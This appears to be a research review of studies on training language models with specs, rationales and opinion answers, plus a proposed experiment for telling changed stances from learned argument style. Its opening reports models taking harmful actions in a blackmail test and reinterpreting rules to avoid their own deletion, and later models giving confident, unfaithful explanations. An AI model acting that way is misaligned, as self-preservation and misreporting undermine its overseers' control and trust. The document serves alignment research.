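More demonstrations could make up for missing documents. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach comparable results. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations didn't include reasoning, and about a tenth as many when they did. At the largest numbers of demonstrations with reasoning, Qwen3 trained without the documents caught up with Qwen3 trained with them, and both were close to zero. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference, and the researchers did only one training run at each size.

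Contradictory examples weakened the effect of training here as well. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the demonstrations, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. When they reversed 20%, the model with the documents returned to its original rate of 67%. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting level only when 80% were reversed.

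### Rules, explanations and subrules

The documents might help mainly because they are detailed, with the reasons adding little. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs based on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower subrules. They made the second and third specs equally long and used the same amount of training text for all three.

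Adding explanations and adding subrules each reduced harmful actions compared with the plain rules. The Decoder accurately emphasises the advantage of explanations over bare lists, but a longer list of rules also helped. Concrete guidance also worked better than broad principles such as behaving "like an ethical human". An explanation of why a rule exists usually suggests when it applies, so explanations may help partly by being more specific. In opinion training, the counterpart of a subrule would be another answer without a rationale, given to a narrower question.

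Explanations had a clearer advantage against one kind of bad reasoning. Models trained on plain rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action the rules were meant to prevent. The table shows how often this happened.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
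| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Khursheed and colleagues found much less benefit from reasons when they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions. All three had the same five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm, favouring America and preferring the listed cheeses. One gave no reasons for the rules, another stated that they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third used American interests to justify the four rules other than favouring America.

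All three models learned to pick the listed cheeses and American companies almost every time, but the reasons clearly changed how they explained those choices. When asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with American reasons cited benefits to America. In the blackmail test, the model with American reasons took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two did so somewhat more often. Khursheed and colleagues ran the training only once for each constitution and consider the differences between constitutions small.

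The constitutions may have been a poor test of the effect of giving reasons. Avoiding harm because it helps America's position in AI is an odd motive, and unlikely to improve a model's judgement about harm. All three constitutions also included a rule to favour America, and the training included practice questions about the rules, with a second model grading the answers. The models therefore learned the pro-America choices directly, whereas those in Li and colleagues' experiment had to infer them from examples about cheese.

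## How to tell a changed stance from a learned way of arguing

We found no experiment in which researchers trained a model on the same opinion questions with and without rationales and then scored its essays. Several studies came close. Dierking and colleagues scored prose but trained only on answers without rationales. Liu and colleagues trained on the same answers with and without rationales, but scored only the options their models picked. Berdoz and colleagues published a few of their models' arguments but scored none.

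### A study of beliefs and mimicry

The title of *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* suggests the missing experiment, a test of whether a model has changed its stance or only learned a way of arguing. In this paper, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos trained three small models towards five positions in American politics, from progressive left to conservative right. They collected politicians' statements from a website and sorted the politicians by which bills they had sponsored together. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions that clearly support or oppose something, and wrote a question for each. The models also learned to rank statements by ideology, fill gaps in party manifestos and identify the subjects of bills.

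In the preprint *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had the models rank held-out statements, take online political quizzes and decide whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills. One quiz scored economic views from −10 to 10. When untrained models played the roles, the progressive-left and centrist versions were 2.44 points apart. After training, they were 7.38 points apart, even though the prompt no longer named an ideology.

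Paschalides and colleagues use "superficial mimicry" to mean taking a position because the prompt calls for it. Their results are evidence that training does more than produce such mimicry. However, the training prompts described every model as having a "strong and unwavering political ideology", without specifying which one. If the quizzes used the same instruction, as the description suggests, the models were still playing a role in the test.

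The study's design can't separate a changed stance from a learned style of arguing. The researchers scored no essays and measured no features of style, and they trained every model on the same mixture of tasks, so no comparison isolates the effect of one kind of text. Quizzes and bill votes have the advantage that eloquence doesn't help, but a model can still match a group by knowing how its members behave. Real progressive-left politicians average 0.114 on the researchers' scale, which runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 0.148 on the bills when it was only told to be progressive left, and 0.238 after fine-tuning. The model matched the politicians better before fine-tuning, so a good match doesn't require a changed stance.

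### Four kinds of training

A more decisive test would train four versions of the same starting model on the same questions, varying only the text after each question.

| Arm | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Bare answers | The answer |
| Matching rationales | The answer, then an argument for it |
| Neutral text | The answer, then an equally long passage that takes no side |
| Balanced arguments | An argument for one side or the other, with no answer |

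For the question about government assistance, the neutral passage could describe how an office processes applications for housing benefit. It should be readable prose and stay on the subject. If it strays from the subject, the rationales might do better simply because they give the model more material about welfare.

When the answer comes first, no model has to write a passage before it chooses, so the choices are comparable across arms. But answer-first training may understate the effect of rationales, because rationale-first training is closer to writing an essay. Researchers could add arms that place the rationale or the neutral text before the answer.

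If each balanced training text argues both sides of a question, the model may learn to write even-handed essays, a different style from the one the rationales teach. It would be better to write a separate one-sided argument for each side of every question and go through the data half as many times. The model then practises the same firm kind of argument as in the rationale arm, without learning to favour a side.

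The first four arms don't rule out the possibility that bare answers might teach the stance but leave the model with too little practice at arguing to express it clearly. In that case, any practice at arguing might help it express the stance, whether or not the arguments matched the answers. A fifth arm that mixes bare answers with balanced arguments would test this.

Each arm with answers also needs two copies of the model, one trained towards each side. Fine-tuning might make a model more likely to express opinions in general, as Terry suspected of the sports-team models, and in a single copy that could look like the intended stance. A trained stance would move the two copies apart, whereas a general increase in expressing opinions would move both the same way.

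### What each explanation predicts

Researchers should separately measure the model's choices on held-out questions, the side it takes in essays on those questions, and its style of argument. The table shows how the possible explanations differ.

| Explanation | Held-out choices | Essay stance | Argumentative style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons carry the stance into prose | Matching rationales do at least as well as bare answers | Matching rationales clearly beat bare answers and neutral text | Changes with rationales and with balanced arguments |
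| Reasons teach only a way of arguing | Matching rationales add nothing to bare answers | Matching rationales add nothing to bare answers | Changes with rationales and with balanced arguments |
| Any extra text helps | Neutral text helps as much as rationales | Neutral text does as well as rationales | Changes little with neutral text |
| Bare answers are enough | All three arms with answers shift about equally | All three arms with answers shift about equally | Depends on the added text |

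A change in style doesn't distinguish the first two explanations, because both predict the same change. The balanced arm shows how style changes when the training favours neither side.

A real result could combine these patterns. For example, neutral text might produce a third of the gain that rationales do, which would suggest that the extra text explains part of the gain and the content of the rationales explains the rest. Neutral text could also make essays more neutral, since the model is trained to write that way. Rationales would then beat neutral text even if they were no better than bare answers, so they need to beat both neutral text and bare answers.

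### An example with 200 essays per arm

In this invented example, researchers train a model to favour bigger government and test it on 200 held-out proposals. In each arm, the model makes one choice and writes one essay per proposal. Before training, it favours bigger government in half of its choices and half of its essays.

| Arm | Choices for bigger government | Essays for bigger government | "Must" and "should" per 1,000 words |
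|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 71% | 56% | 4 |
| Matching rationales | 70% | 69% | 9 |
| Neutral text | 72% | 55% | 4 |
| Balanced arguments | 51% | 50% | 9 |

Adding rationales didn't change the model's choices, but its essays took the trained side more often. Training on balanced arguments produced the same firm style but didn't make the essays favor either side, so practice at arguing can't explain the shift by itself. This pattern would support the idea that training on reasons for a stance makes the model more likely to take that stance in its essays.

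The gap also has to be too large to be chance. For two arms with n essays each, the standard error of the difference between their shares, p₁ and p₂, is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

When both shares are near 50% and n is 200 in each arm, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a gap under about 10 points is inconclusive. In the example, the rationale arm is 14 points ahead of the neutral arm, with an interval from about 5 to 23 points.

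If the rationale arm had scored 58%, the gap would have been 3 points and the interval about −7 to 13. The researchers couldn't then have concluded that rationales teach only style, because a useful effect of 10 points would still have been possible. Even a true gap of 10 points would fall short of the threshold about half the time. They would need nearly 1,600 essays per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

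### Essays on the same topic

These calculations treat every essay as a separate piece of evidence. But a model that has learned an argument about gun control may repeat it in essays on background checks, licences and magazine sizes. If the training happened to work well on guns, all of those essays will take the trained side.

Writing several essays from one prompt helps even less. For *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues generated five short replies to each political prompt. With Cohere's Command A, the five replies fell on both sides of neutral for fewer than 1% of prompts. The rate was higher for some models, up to 17.4% for one, but a second reply usually added little information about which side the model took.

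The size of an effect can also vary by topic. When the researchers replaced a politically loaded term with one that the other side prefers, stances moved by an average of 0.28 points out of 5 on immigration and 1.10 on Gaza. To allow for this, they also calculated standard errors that treat replies on the same topic as related. Most results held up, but the p-value for one effect in Command A's multiple-choice answers rose from 0.017 to 0.102, so that effect was no longer significant.

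In the invented example, the 200 proposals might cover 20 topics, with ten proposals each. Comparing the arms within each topic removes any differences in difficulty that they share, but the effect of the rationales can still vary. If σ is the standard deviation of the true effect across topics, k is the number of topics and m is the number of essays per topic in each arm, then:

SE = √((σ² + v/m)/k)

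Here v is the chance variance of a single essay, summed across the arms. If the effect varies by 25 points across topics, σ is 0.25 and v is about 0.44 near an even split.

| Topics | Essays per topic in each arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | 5.8 points |

With 20 topics, a gap must be about 15 points to be convincing, so the 14-point gap in the example falls just short. Writing ten times as many essays on the same 20 topics would still give a larger standard error than writing 200 essays on 200 topics.

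Training adds another source of variation. All the essays in an arm may come from a single trained model, and retraining it with the examples in a different order might give a different result. Generating more essays from one model can't measure this variation, so each arm needs several training runs.

### Asking for an essay without asking for a side

Asking a model for an essay can hide its stance. If a user asks for a speech in favour of gun control, a good assistant writes one whatever view it would express by default.

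In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared requests for writing with requests for information and for the model's opinion. A language model wrote the prompts, using real user prompts as examples. Three judge models rated the replies, and Chalkidis converted the ratings to a scale from −2 to +2. The table shows the average for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini on climate change. Negative scores indicate support for urgent action, and positive scores indicate support for a more moderate approach.

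| Side the user's prompt favours | Request for writing | Request for an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Urgent action | −1.98 | −1.04 |
| A more moderate approach | +1.00 | −0.14 |

The model's replies shifted with the user's position by three points on the scale when it was asked for writing, but by less than one when it was asked for an opinion. Chalkidis concludes that one-sided writing requests mostly measure compliance. In the four-arm test, such requests could make every arm look the same, because a compliant model will argue for either side.

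Essay prompts should therefore name the question and leave the side open, but this can be hard to do. Chalkidis compared more natural prompts with templates that had a slot for the topic. Some neutral templates asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". Writing requests with this wording scored −1.56, against −0.06 for the neutral prompts in the table. Chalkidis suggests that the model took the phrase to mean that climate change is severe. Across all the neutral prompts, replies to templates averaged 0.48 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.07 for replies to the more natural prompts.

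A leading prompt is a problem even when every arm gets the same one. If it pushes nearly all the essays to one side, training has little room to make a difference. Loaded terms cause a similar problem, so researchers could write two versions of each prompt, one in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and average the results.

Asking a model to argue one side is still a useful separate test of what it can do. Dierking and colleagues found that when their trained models were told to choose the other side's answer and didn't, they usually couldn't recognise which answer it was either. Further training on recognition questions restored much of their ability to take the other side, and they mostly kept their trained default. A model can therefore have a default stance and still argue against it, so a convincing essay for the other side doesn't show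 that the stance is weak.

Researchers should also measure separate baselines for essays and multiple-choice answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, models with no new training took the same side in multiple-choice answers and short written replies in only 70.6% of matched cases. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the answer format substantially shifts the opinions models appear to hold. If a trained model chooses one side and writes for the other, the inconsistency could predate the training, so researchers would have to check whether it happens more often than before.

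### Firm prose and strong opinions

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* how much a model's style can change without its judgement improving. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and had a version of Google's Gemma 4 argue each one using an ethical theory. The model wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs for the quality of the argument, and learned from its own verdicts. The reward did not favour any particular decision.

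During training, the model's answers came to include more words such as "must" and "should", and fewer such as "because", "though" and "even if". The shift was largely the same whichever ethical theory the model argued from. On everyday requests for advice, the share of indirect, hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But when the researchers presented a conflict from each person's side in turn, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, only slightly less often than before (45.3%). Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

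These were moral questions, and the model had no written rationales to copy, so the result doesn't show what rationales do to political opinions. It does show that firmer prose can't be used as a measure of stance. It also gives a reason to distrust judges, because "must"-type words had the strongest link to the judge's preference of all the features the researchers examined. That judge rated the quality of arguments, but one that rates stance could have a similar weakness.

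On a five-point scale, a difference in how firmly essays argue could look like a difference in stance. Suppose 60% of the essays in each of two arms support a policy and 40% oppose it. In the arm with hedged essays, a judge gives supporting essays a 4 and opposing essays a 2, while in the arm with firm essays it gives them a 5 and a 1. The averages are 3.2 and 3.4, so the firm arm appears twice as far from the neutral score of 3, even though the two arms have the same share of essays on each side.

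Counting the essays on each side avoids that error but can introduce another. Suppose 60% of the essays in both arms are supportive, but the judge calls a third of the hedged essays on each side neutral, and only 5% of the firm ones. It would then count 40% of the hedged arm as supportive and 57% of the firm arm, a 17-point gap with no difference in stance. Leaving out the neutral essays gives the correct 60% in both arms. But training may also make a model more willing to take a side, and leaving out neutral essays would hide that. It is best to report the average score, the share of essays on each side and the share that is neutral.

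Style needs its own measures. Without a judge, a program can count words of necessity, concessions and hedges, and measure sentence length. The comparison has to adjust for essay length, because longer essays contain more of almost everything. In the study of moral dilemmas, the rise in words like "must" shrank from 1.01 to 0.26 standard deviations once De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues controlled for answer length.

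### Three judges and a human check

*Framing the Narrative* uses a good procedure for measuring stance. Three model judges score each reply without knowing which version of the experiment it comes from, and the median is used. In the four-arm test, the judges likewise shouldn't know which arm a reply comes from. Three people also rated 200 of the replies, spread evenly across ten topics. Their median rating was within one point of the models' median for 95% of the replies, but the two medians fell in the same category (for, against or neutral) for only 80.5%. The people agreed with one another on the category about 76% of the time, so some replies were hard to classify.

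Using several judges matters most when the outcome is a count. The researchers measured how often a change of terminology moved a written reply to the other side. For the seven models with public weights, the rate was 9.8% using the median of the judges' scores, but 7.8% using one judge alone and 20.5% using another. Average effects depended much less on the judge. The share of essays on the trained side is also based on a count, so a single strict or lenient judge could change it considerably.

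The human check should include essays from every arm. In *Framing the Narrative*, the judges agreed much less about replies from the three closed models than about the others. Another risk is that bare-answer training can make a model's writing worse. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to classify the often incoherent answers of models without assistant training, and reported only modest agreement with human ratings (Cohen's kappa of 0.41).

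The judges should be outside models that stay the same throughout. When the Gemma model scored its own advice, the share of indirect replies fell by 19.3 points after training. When a larger model that had not been trained in the experiment scored the same replies, the share fell by 10.6 points. A judge's political leanings could also affect its scores. Zhang and colleagues told their reader to pick the answer that best fit the rationale rather than the one it agreed with, and Chalkidis used judge models from companies in China, Europe and the United States.

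Judges who aren't told which arm an essay came from can still see its style. Researchers could measure how much style biases the ratings by writing pairs of essays that take the same position for the same reasons, one firmly and one with hedges. If the judges rate the firm versions as more extreme, the difference shows how much of a gap between arms could come from style alone.

### Whether the reasons drive the choice

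A model might take the trained side in both its choices and its essays but give reasons that have little to do with why it chose that side. Testing for this requires changing the reason and seeing whether the choice changes too. Neither Zhang and colleagues' consistency scores nor the contradictory elaborations Terry collected can test for it.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used this idea for simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a message is positive or negative. They hid each word of a text in turn and measured the effect on the model's answer:

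influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text with the word hidden)

In "I hate waking up early", the word that most influences a model's answer might be "hate". Two models were trained to name that word, hide it, or replace it so that the answer would change. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the text in line with it changed the model's answer.

Training on these explanations made the models' explanations more faithful in 15 of 18 comparisons. When the larger model explained its answers about positive and negative messages, the share of explanations that passed the test rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when the model named a word, and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it replaced one. Training on correct answers alone raised faithfulness in six of the 18 comparisons, and never by as much as four points, so learning to answer did little to teach the models to explain their answers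 faithfully. Even after training on explanations, usually more than half of the explanations still failed the test.

Those explanations came from measurements of the model's own behaviour. A synthetic rationale for a survey answer comes from another model, which has access to the answer but not to what led the trained model to choose it. Copying such rationales is unlikely to teach a model to report its reasons accurately, although training might cause the model to start basing its answers on the copied reasons.

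In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

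The researchers used thousands of such cases to train models to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. But when a second model was trained on data about the first, it predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. So the improvement seems to come from learning how a model tends to behave, and there was no sign that the models had special access to their own workings.

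Training on written explanations of the same cases had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues gave the trained models' explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The trained models had learned to sound as if they knew the cause, even though the explanations they were trained on were backed by experiments. This is close to the worry about opinion rationales.

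The same kind of edit would work for opinions. Suppose a model chooses more government assistance and writes that wages have not kept up with rents. Researchers could add a sentence to the question stating that wages have risen faster than rents, then ask the question 30 times with and without the addition. If the model still chooses more assistance every time, that reason probably wasn't decisive. They would also need a comparison sentence unrelated to the reason, since any change in wording can affect an answer.

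Editing the prompt to remove a reason works better for facts than for values, because a sentence in the prompt can't easily remove a belief that everyone deserves a decent home. A model may also have several reasons that are each sufficient, so removing one changes nothing. Comparing the differently trained models is therefore more useful than any single result. If the model trained on matching rationales responds to these edits more than the one trained on bare answers, the reasons have probably become part of how it chooses. If both models respond only slightly and to the same degree, the rationales may be a learned defence of the answer, even where the stance has changed.
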